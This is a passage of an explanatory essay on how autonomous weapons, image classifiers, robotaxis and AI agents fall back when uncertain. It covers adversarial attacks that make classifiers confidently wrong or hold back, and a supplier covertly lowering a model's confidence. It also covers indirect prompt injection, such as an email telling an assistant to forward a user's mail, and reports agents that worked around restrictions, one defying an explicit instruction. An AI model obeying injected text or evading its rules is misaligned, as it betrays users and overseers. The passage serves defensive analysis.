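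The reply is weaker against a jammer that transmits in pulses. Oktenli points out that pulsed jamming takes fewer resources and is harder to locate, and treats it as a reason for slow recovery, because pulses could otherwise restore permission at a bad moment. But the slower the recovery, the less jamming an enemy needs to deny permission. Under the three-reading rule, an enemy who spoils one reading in every three keeps the weapon from ever regaining permission, while the symmetric rule would leave it permitted two-thirds of the time. A second source of evidence would help here too, because the enemy would then have to disrupt both.

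Weapons that hold fire when they lose their signal still give the enemy some sanctuary, and whether an army can accept that depends on the weapon. A loitering munition that holds back near civilians misses a target that may still be there tomorrow. An interceptor that holds back during a mass drone attack lets the attackers through. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring a person to approve every interception in such an attack can lead to more deaths than letting the system fire under preset rules. Oktenli accepts that a short-range defensive system needs a different recovery rule. The Pentagon's directive requires a weapon that can't stay within its limits to end the engagement or ask an operator, but a jammed weapon can't reach its operator. A commander who loses ten drones a day to that rule will want to relax it, much as the US Air Force bypassed the strong link on its F-4s to keep the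 aircraft ready.

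## Target recognition and other models that decline to answer

A drone with a working radio link and an accurate position can still mistake an ambulance for an army truck. Target recognition usually relies on a neural network trained on labelled images, and the network labels every image, however poor the view. Engineers can let the system abstain instead, so that the weapon holds fire, observes the target again or refers the decision to an operator.

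The simplest method uses the network's own scores. A network that distinguishes four kinds of vehicle produces four numbers that add up to one, and engineers treat the largest as its confidence. If that number falls below a threshold, the system abstains.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose the penalty is 100 for a wrong answer, 5 for abstaining and zero for a right answer. If the chance of error is *p*, the average penalty for answering is 100*p*. The system should answer only when this is less than 5, which means the chance of error must be below 5%.

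In the general form of Chow's rule given in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), an error costs 1, abstaining costs *c*, and the system abstains whenever its highest probability is 1 − *c* or less. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) traces this line of research to Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970. Raising *c* lowers the threshold. If a missile may be heading for a ship, for example, holding fire might cost 0.5 instead of 0.05, and the rule would then permit firing at any chance of error below 50%.

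The system only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with *c* = 0.2, it makes no difference whether the probability is 88% or 96%. But a network's confidence is only an estimate of the probability, and it may fall on the wrong side of the threshold. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are known exactly, and in practice nobody knows them exactly.

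Two measures describe how an abstaining model performs. Coverage is the share of inputs on which it acts, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) credits El-Yaniv and Wiener with setting out the trade-off between them in 2010. Take an invented model that labels 1,000 vehicles and would get 100 wrong if it answered every time:

| Acts when confidence is at least | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Total cost |
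|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always acts) | 100% | 100 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 32 | 4% | 4,200 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8 | 1.3% | 2,800 |
| 0.99 | 40% | 2 | 0.5% | 3,200 |

The last column gives the total penalty, counting 100 for each error and 5 for each abstention. It is lowest at a threshold of 0.95, as Chow's rule predicts. When its confidence is between 0.80 and 0.95, the model gets 24 of 200 vehicles wrong (12%), so abstaining gives a lower penalty. Between 0.95 and 0.99, it gets 6 of 200 wrong (3%), so it should act.

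Raising the threshold lowers the selective risk only because this model's errors are concentrated among its low scores. If the errors were spread evenly over all scores, a higher threshold would reduce coverage and leave the selective risk at 10%.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A network trained on only four kinds of military vehicle has no label for a tractor. Its four scores still add up to one, and one of them may be high. An out-of-distribution detector gives each image a familiarity score and rejects images that score too low. Some detectors reuse the network's confidence. Others measure how far the image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation, or how much the score changes when they alter the image slightly.

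*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) describes a detector called ROSS, which makes 25 noisy copies of each image, takes the median of their scores, and adds a bonus if the image already looks familiar and its scores stay stable. The researchers tested it on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and drew the unfamiliar images from six other collections. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, one version of ROSS also accepted 46% of the unfamiliar ones, although nobody had altered them to deceive it.

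Another common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%, and this version of ROSS reached 85%.

### Conformal prediction

Instead of a single label, conformal prediction gives a set of labels that contains the true one with a guaranteed probability. The version that Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, describe works like this:

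1. Choose a tolerable error rate *α*, for instance 10%.
2. Take some labelled images that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and score how badly the network did on each. A common score is 1 minus its confidence in the true label.
3. Sort the scores. With 99 images, take the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 90. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new image, include every label whose score is 0.7 or less, which means every label with a confidence of at least 0.3.

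If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked. There is a 90% chance that it is among the lowest 90, which means the true label is in the set. In general, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − *α*. This holds however bad the network is, because a bad network produces larger sets.

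A weapon could use this by firing only when the set contains a single label and that label is a permitted target. But the guarantee is an average over all images. If 95% of the vehicles are army trucks and 5% are ambulances, the sets can include the right label for 90% of vehicles overall while including it for 92% of the trucks and only 52% of the ambulances.

The guarantee also does not apply separately to single-label sets. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 sets contain several labels and always include the true one, while 100 of the 300 single-label sets are wrong. The true label is in 900 of the 1,000 sets, as guaranteed, but the weapon would have the wrong label in a third of the cases where it was ready to fire.

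The guarantee also assumes that the calibration images and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. This assumption can easily fail in war, for example when the calibration images come from a summer exercise and the new ones show vehicles under snow. It also fails when half the vehicles in the calibration set are military but almost every vehicle on the road is civilian, just as almost every aircraft over Iraq in 2003 was friendly.

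### Attacks that make a model confident and wrong

An enemy can break the assumption deliberately. Researchers usually study this with small pixel changes that people barely notice but that mislead the network. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes two possible results for conformal prediction. The prediction set may become too small or lose the true label, which in a weapon would be a missed activation and could lead to a wrongful strike. Or the set may keep the true label but grow too large to be useful, which is a false activation.

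Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated ten early methods for detecting doctored images, taken from seven papers, by tailoring the attack to each detector. Those detectors are now outdated, but tests should still use an attacker who knows how the detector works.

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, examined classifiers that had trained on attacked images in order to resist them. They let the classifiers abstain on CIFAR-10 while a strong standard attack changed each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. Three established training methods gave these results:

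| Training method | Correct under attack, without abstaining | Coverage at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES-AWP | 52% | 26% |
| IKL-AT | 55% | 23% |
| TRADES-EMFF | 50% | 18% |

A model that was always more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones could have acted on more than half of the images at the same risk. These models could act on only a quarter or less because they gave many wrong answers with high confidence. The most accurate of the three also had lower coverage than the second most accurate, so accuracy under attack is a poor guide to how well a model abstains.

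Sournac and colleagues' own training method improved both accuracy and the ranking of errors, but their combined measure of risk and coverage was still four to five times worse under attack than on clean images.

Attacks can make a model more certain as it becomes less accurate. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports this on most of 16 datasets for CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. The attacks changed each pixel value by at most one step on a 255-step scale.

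Out-of-distribution detectors are just as vulnerable. Stoica and colleagues attacked them in both directions on CIFAR-10, again with changes of up to 8 steps. The figures are AUROC, so 50% is a coin toss:

| Detector | Unfamiliar images disguised as familiar | Familiar images disguised as unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Network's highest confidence | 3.8% | 27.9% |
| PRO-fDBD, an earlier detector | 19.6% | 54.1% |
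| ROSS, best version | 58.8% | 59.1% |

An AUROC of 3.8% means a disguised unfamiliar image scored as more familiar than a genuine familiar one about 96% of the time. PRO-fDBD gave some protection in one direction and little in the other. ROSS did better in both, but its best version still accepted 82% of the disguised images when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

ROSS's protection also reduces its ordinary performance. In one version with little added noise, AUROC was 91% on clean images and 19% on disguised unfamiliar ones. With heavy noise, the figures were 59% and 50%. Stoica and colleagues mostly attacked the underlying score instead of the finished detector. Their attacks on the whole detector did less damage, but given Carlini and Wagner's results, it would be better to have outsiders try too.

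Training a classifier to resist attacks doesn't solve this problem. *HALO* (2025) shows why with a simple two-dimensional example, in which the model has to be trained on attacks on both familiar and unfamiliar data. *RODEO* (2025) presents an outlier detector built to withstand attack. On a CIFAR-10 test in which only one class counts as familiar, the detector's AUROC fell from 87% to 69% under a strong attack, and ranged from 54% to 80% depending on the class. This fall is much smaller than the one Stoica and colleagues reported, but they used a different test.

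### Attacks that make a model hold back

An enemy who only wants to survive can make the weapon's model unsure rather than confidently wrong. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (Bao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that enlarges conformal sets even when the attacker doesn't know which error rate the defender chose. Against one model trained to resist attacks, it increased the average set from 1.5 labels to 4.0 on CIFAR-10, and from 8.8 to 32.3 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

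The sets still contained the true label about 90% of the time, as guaranteed, because Bao and colleagues had attacked the calibration images in the same way as the test images, which kept the two exchangeable. But a weapon that needs a single label would have held fire much more often.

Making an undefended model overconfident seems easier than making it underconfident. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) reports this directly, and Stoica and colleagues' figures for the simplest detector are consistent with it. This is dangerous in weapons because overconfidence is the error that leads to wrongful strikes.

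Some attacks take place long before the weapon is in use. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes attackers who corrupt the training data so that many inputs trigger the fallback. If the fallback is a human reviewer, the attack also uses up reviewers' time. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) shows that a model's owner can also lower its confidence on chosen inputs while keeping its labels correct. A dishonest supplier could use this to make a weapon hold fire whenever it detects one type of vehicle, and an acceptance test that measured only accuracy would miss it.

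One way to make conformal prediction more robust, used by Massena and colleagues, is to include every label that could have qualified under any pixel change up to a chosen size. The guarantee then covers every attack up to that size, but the sets are larger. They reduce the computation by using networks whose output can change only by a limited amount for a given change in input. They also found a mathematical mistake in an earlier paper's guarantee for sets under attack. A later paper had repeated the mistake, so even a published proof needs checking before a weapon depends on it.

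Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, attack the calibration images instead. With a 90% target, their method kept coverage between 88% and 92% for a range of attack strengths around the one they assumed, so designers would have to guess roughly how strong the enemy's attack will be. They also used a simple one-step attack, and a determined enemy would use a better one.

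### Aerial and military images

An enemy usually can't edit a drone's camera images but can lay a printed panel beside a truck. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) tests such panels, called adversarial patches, against software that finds vehicles in aerial images. In digital tests, the patches cut mean average precision, a standard detection score, from 34% to between 6% and 14%. Patches on the ground around a vehicle worked better than patches on the vehicle.

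If the detector misses a vehicle altogether, it produces no confidence score to which an abstention rule could apply. When the vehicle is a hidden army truck, the result is the same as holding fire. But missing a bus parked beside a target could be disastrous, because a collateral-damage estimator like the one in Arkin's ethical governor can count only the civilians that the sensors detect.

*Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for software that recognises landmines and unexploded ordnance. The method runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. Two standard attacks made the network misclassify images, but its uncertainty rose sharply, so an abstention rule could have caught the errors. However, the demonstration used only a few images, and the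 attacks aimed only to change the label, whereas Carlini and Wagner's approach would also aim to keep the uncertainty low.

Many military systems use radar images, which look different from photographs. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, lists coping with new kinds of target, deliberate image changes and jamming among the requirements. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tests unfamiliar inputs by combining measured and simulated radar images of ten military targets with outliers that include converted photographs of objects and pure noise. Such outliers should be easy to reject. A civilian lorry with the outline of a missile launcher would be a harder and more important test.

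### Language models that answer anyway

Language models that help military staff may also be asked questions that nobody can answer from the available evidence. If an officer asks how many people are in a building and the latest image is three days old, the model should say that the number can't be determined.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions rested on false premises, some had no known answer, and others lacked essential information, such as one that asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. The researchers created some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting necessary facts from ordinary problems. Another language model judged whether each response declined to answer, and it was 88% accurate on a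 sample that people had checked.

Models declined anywhere from nearly all the unanswerable questions in one dataset to almost none in MediQ, a medical dataset. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the models they were built from. Abstention fell by an average of 24% in the reasoning models, which often made up the missing information. Their written reasoning expressed more doubt, but they still gave a definite final answer. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its ability to decline the others either stayed the same or got worse.

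Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct answers during training teaches models to answer even when they should abstain. Adding an instruction that described when to abstain helped models do so without causing many unnecessary refusals. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores do not describe current models.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to decline it. Developers can train a model to decline, or leave it unchanged and use a separate rule to reject its less confident answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that the apparent advantage of training comes largely from better answers and little from better decisions about when to abstain. This supports keeping the decision outside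 the model, where engineers can inspect it and change the threshold.

For some staff questions, the system could use a fixed check that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. For example, the check could block any answer about who is in a building unless the system has an image of that building from the past hour.

### A fixed check with a wrong score

Suppose a permission check allows a weapon release only when the reported confidence is at least 95%. It will block every release at 94%, but it cannot verify that the score is accurate. If the network reports 99% for an image on which its real chance of being right is 60%, the check permits a shot with an expected loss of 40, when holding fire would have meant a loss of 5.

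Raising the threshold reduces ordinary errors. In the earlier table, raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 cut them from eight to two. But a higher threshold does little against an attacker who can push the score to 0.999.

The check can limit the damage from a false score by also testing facts that do not come from the network, such as the weapon's location, the age of its authorisation and the number of shots it has fired. If the operator confines a drone with two missiles to an ammunition depot with no civilians nearby, a false score may waste both missiles but is unlikely to kill a bystander. Spoofed satellite signals could remove this protection by falsifying the drone's position.

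A second check on the target is useful only if it can fail independently of the first. Another network trained on similar photographs may not be independent enough, because attacks designed for one model often work on others. Radar gives better protection because the enemy then has to deceive two different sensors in a consistent way.

A runtime monitor can also track the scores over time to detect broad changes, though it would not detect a single disguised truck. If a model that normally abstains on 40% of vehicles starts abstaining on 90%, or on none, its surroundings or inputs have probably changed, and the monitor can withdraw permission to attack until an operator has investigated.

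The safest design lets a low score block an attack but never lets a high score authorise one by itself. An enemy who inflates the score then can't trigger an attack unless every other condition is also met. Lowering the score can still make the weapon hold fire, much as jamming can.

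## Driverless cars: when stopping is not safe

A weapon that fails to identify its target can usually hold fire, but a driverless car that stops because its software is unsure is still in the road, where another vehicle may hit it or an ambulance may get stuck behind it. Investigators have published second-by-second accounts of some of these cars' failures. These accounts are the best public evidence on how safe a "safe state" is, meaning the state a system falls back to when it can't continue normally.

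Engineers call a driverless car's safe state the minimal risk condition. SAE International, a standards body, defines it in its document J3016 as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, objects that the name overstates how safe stopping is. Stopping may be less risky than driving on, but the risk may still not be small, and J3016 itself disclaims any judgement about safety.

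Much depends on where the car stops. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran robotaxis in San Francisco, sorted equipment faults into five "degraded states". A filing by Cruise (2024) to a California regulator describes them. In the mildest, the car just carried on working for the rest of its shift. The other four were:

| State | What the car has lost | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A safety system has a tolerable fault | Finishes the trip under stricter limits and returns for repair |
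| 3 | It may soon be unable to drive properly | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Part of its main driving system | Slows gradually and steers clear of places such as intersections |
| 5 | All of its main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The more equipment a car has lost, the worse the place where it stops, because reaching a good place takes working sensors and steering.

### One second without braking

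On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people who cross outside a crosswalk. It switched her classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and at each switch it discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record it could not detect that she was crossing, so it predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane.

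The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. A rule called action suppression then kept it from braking for one second, while it checked that the hazard was real or the test operator took over. Uber had added the rule because it was worried about false activations, which would make the car brake violently. After that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. In that situation, the system was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually, but not to brake hard only to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

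The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the suppression's effect. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking at up to 5 m/s³, a limit Uber later raised to 20 m/s³.

| Response from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| Braking suppressed, as happened | 39 mph |
| Immediate braking under the old limits | About 30 mph |
| Immediate braking with the later build-up limit | About 22 mph |

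These estimates ignore any lag in the brakes. They suggest that the limit on abrupt braking mattered about as much as the one-second delay. Both were meant to protect against harsh braking on false alarms. A slower car would also have arrived a little later, when the woman might have been out of its path.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. With its emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the braking system was meant to handle pedestrians. Still, Volvo's system was a second monitor that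 did not depend on Uber's faulty classifications, and the two companies made the systems compatible after the crash.

That left the operator as the fallback. She was looking down for five of the last six seconds, and the NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. An attentive operator would probably have seen the woman in time. But under the suppression rule, the car made no sound when the suppression began and gave its warning only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Even an immediate warning would have left 1.2 seconds, and the engineering firm Exponent cites average reaction times of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for hazards that drivers expect in its report on the later Cruise crash.

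Auto GCAS, which pulls fighters up before they hit the ground, also waits to avoid false activations, but it calculates how long it can wait and still save the aircraft. Uber's delay was fixed at one second, and it began only when it was already too late for gentle braking.

After the crash, Uber removed the delay and let the software brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. Uber reported no rise in false alarms, so the delay may have had little benefit. However, by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph, and the car had been travelling at 45 mph before the crash.

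### Pulling over with a person underneath

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi with nobody aboard. The robotaxi braked, hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. What it did next comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by Exponent:

| Seconds after impact | Event |
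|---|---|
| 0 | The software detects a collision but places it at the side of the car |
| 1.78 | The car stops with the pedestrian underneath |
| 1.83 | The car moves off to pull over |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the car is still pulling over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation puts the car in a degraded state, and it starts to stop |
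| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed. The car was carrying out a manoeuvre Cruise had designed to get it out of traffic after a minor collision.

Cruise's software had two main responses to a collision, and it chose between them partly by where the car had been hit. After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. The software located the impact from its last record of the pedestrian's position. At that moment the car's bodywork hid most of her from the laser sensors, which could detect only a raised leg, so the software recorded a side impact and chose to pull over.

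Even with the wrong diagnosis, the car had no reason to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the map showed the edge of that lane incorrectly, so the software searched for a better place to stop. If either the diagnosis or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed still.

The software's poor view of the pedestrian made a fallback necessary and also led it to pick the wrong fallback. Similarly, one electrical fault in the F-16 at Osan confused the pilot and disabled the system meant to protect him in that state. A fallback is more dependable if choosing it doesn't require the information that has just proved unreliable.

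Cruise could have used a simpler rule. When deciding how to respond to a collision, its software already treated any object that wasn't a motor vehicle or similarly large as a possible person. A fixed check could have served as a latched fallback, keeping the car stationary after a collision with any such object, on any side, until a person released it. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff before moving after a collision. In this case, they connected within five seconds of the impact, so a wait of a few seconds would have let them connect before the car moved, though they would have needed more time to understand the video.

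The car eventually stopped because of a check on its wheels that did not involve recognising a person. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The check worked only because the pedestrian's body happened to disturb the wheels.

Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise paid for the report, which makes this finding against the company somewhat more credible. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems, and its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the new version would have kept the car stationary.

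San Francisco officials and residents had complained for months about robotaxis that stopped and blocked the street, which gave Cruise a reason to want its cars to move. Koopman suspects that this criticism influenced the design. Waymo's experience two years later showed that the complaint was serious.

### When the whole fleet asks for help

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, at which drivers take turns, and sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests for confirmation came in a "concentrated spike". The requests backed up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic jams.

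The trouble came from correlated abstention, in which many systems stop for the same reason at the same time. Each car was behaving cautiously, and one car waiting a minute at a junction is a small nuisance.

A hypothetical fleet shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars share 50 remote workers, and each request takes half a minute to answer. The workers can then answer 100 requests a minute. On an ordinary day each car sends one request an hour, or about 17 a minute across the fleet. The workers start on each request immediately, and eight or nine cars are standing still at any time.

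Then the lights go out, and each car needs an answer after every five minutes of driving. At first the cars send 200 requests a minute, twice what the workers can handle. Stopped cars accumulate until only 500 are still moving, which brings the requests down to the 100 a minute that the workers can handle. The other 500 are stopped in the street, and each waits about five minutes for an answer.

If the cars stopped independently, half the fleet would practically never stop at once. A company that had planned for ordinary days would have found no warning of a mass stop in its records. Doubling the workforce to 100 would cut the number of stopped cars to roughly 90, but those workers would be idle more than 90% of the time on ordinary days.

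The power cut also affected the phone network, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The outage therefore made help harder to get just as the cars needed more of it. A car that needs a person's approval is in more trouble if it also loses its connection, much as a jammed drone can't ask its operator what to do.

Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, notes that some stopped robotaxis also blocked others, so workers might have had to free them in a particular order. That is hard to do with a system that handles each car's request separately.

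The delay also affected emergency services. A summary of a later city hearing by SFCTA, San Francisco's transport authority, says that at least three of the cars got in their way, holding up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. One of these was the fire at the electricity company that had caused the power cut. The same surge also slowed responses on the hotline that emergency crews use to get a car moved.

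Fortune (2025) reports Koopman's view that this was an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right but incomplete. The company could have recalled the fleet sooner. It eventually suspended its service and had the cars pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. But the rule for when a car requests help was also part of the design. Waymo said it had adopted the confirmation checks out of caution when it was a much smaller operation.

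Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". The cars should then send fewer requests to remote workers, and fewer cars should stop. But this also means that nobody checks some decisions that a person would have checked before. Waymo has not published how often its remote workers answered "no". If they almost never did, the requests were mostly false activations and dropping them removes little protection. The figure of 7,000 crossings can't show whether this was the case, because it counts only successful crossings.

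Armies would face the same problem with a large group of drones that all refer doubtful targets to a few operators. The system might work well in exercises with one doubtful target at a time. In a real attack, smoke or jamming could make every drone unsure at once, and most requests would go unanswered until it was too late. Preset rules for what each drone does when nobody answers would then matter more than the operators' judgement.

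### Driving into a construction site

In November 2026, Waymo had the opposite problem, as its cars kept going when they should have stayed out. Three entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting on 11 November.

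The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because workers and their vehicles are in these closures. It had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents on 18 May, and Waymo had made corrections that evidently didn't fix the problem. The ban lasts until the company shows that a new fix works. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets. It had offered freeway rides in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Potter counts this as the second freeway halt of the year in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

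These were missed activations, because the cars entered closed lanes, which were outside the conditions in which they were meant to drive. A map can't show a closure that a road crew set up an hour ago, so a car has to recognise cones, signs and parked trucks. If it fails, a monitor that relies on the same recognition would miss the closure too.

Stopping is also a worse fallback on a freeway than on a city street. A driver approaching a stopped car at 25 mph has several times as long to react as one at 65 mph and needs roughly a seventh of the braking distance. A driverless car that cannot confidently interpret a row of cones therefore has worse options on a freeway, and it needs to detect the problem much earlier.

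The state's order replaced this difficult judgement with a simple permission check. Software can determine from a map whether a road is a freeway, without having to recognise traffic cones. However, the order also keeps the cars off freeways that have no roadworks.

### What 270 million miles can show

Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

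This is the company's own analysis, and the result depends on which human drivers it treats as comparable. But a difference that large over that distance is unlikely to be luck. If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same miles, an 82% reduction means 820 fewer crashes. Anyone who argues for taking the cars off city streets would have to account for that reduction.

The total is much less informative about rare failures. Cruise estimated that its pull-over fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles when the crash happened. The chance of at least one such crash in that distance was about 40% at a rate of one per 10 million miles, and about 5% at one per 100 million. So Cruise could easily have driven another few million miles with the fault in place and no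 sign of it in its crash statistics.

A fault that causes one such crash every 100 million miles would be expected to cause about three over 270 million miles. Adding those to the 180 crashes in the example would lower the reduction from 82% to 81.7%. The difference would be too small to notice, although each of the three crashes might involve a person trapped under a car. If a particular kind of failure had never happened in those 270 million miles, the 3/*n* rule would show only that it happens less than once every 90 million miles.

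Crash counts also don't measure how badly the safe state performed. The Cruise collision would have counted as one injury crash whether the car stayed still or dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The 40-minute ambulance delay in San Francisco would not count as a crash, whatever happened to the patient. The construction closures would not count either, since Waymo says they caused no collisions or injuries.

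Miles driven are an especially poor measure of how well a fleet handles correlated failures, which affect many cars at once. If 1,000 cars each drive 20 miles during a power cut, they add 20,000 miles to the record but test the fleet's response to a power cut only once. A company learns more about that response by simulating a blackout, with realistic limits on its remote staff and phone network, than by adding another million miles of ordinary traffic. Ordinary driving also can't test for the possibility Axios raises, that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block the roads people need to escape an earthquake, flood or fire.

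## AI agents: permission checks on tools and robots

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs it can call to send an email, pay a bill, run code or move a robot. Unlike a driverless car, which acts on what its sensors detect, an agent acts largely on what it reads. It reads a request, calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next.

A language model receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and it may follow instructions in either. For example, a stranger could email someone's AI assistant and tell it to forward all of that person's emails to a third party (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

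Developers train models to ignore such text, but the training can fail. Agents also sometimes break rules when no attacker is involved. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases of their agents working around restrictions. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, describes another agent that found a way around the rules of its task, used it despite an explicit instruction not to, and saved it for later.

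A check outside the model still works when the model's restraint fails, which is why Oktenli wants one for weapons and why Anderson's reference monitor sat outside the programs it controlled. This kind of check suits agents because they affect the outside world only through tool calls. A fixed rule can test each call's name and specific arguments, such as a recipient and an amount.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting at 3 pm:

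1. A "privileged" language model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the messages. It writes a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the messages and returns an address. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the channel cannot make it send anything.
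4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from that value inherits the labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the arguments and their labels and allows or refuses the call. The policies are ordinary functions that people write in advance.

An attacker who posts in the channel cannot add a step to the program, but may still trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The program would then run its planned steps using the attacker's address. A policy can prevent this by blocking any address that came from an untrusted source, but it would also block the legitimate request, because Bob's real address came from the same channel.

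*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model when policy checking was off. With checking on, every attack failed, but the agent also completed far fewer tasks.

DeepMind's own evaluation counted two attacks as successful. One was a scoring error, because the agent had only quoted hotel reviews word for word and the test counted the quotation as a successful attack. In the other, the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a document, which included an instruction to make a payment. CaMeL's designers do not count this among the threats they set out to stop. It is a hard case for any check, because a user who tells an agent to obey a document gives its author some of the user's authority.

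### Progent and AgentSpec

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) allows the agent to read untrusted text but checks each tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

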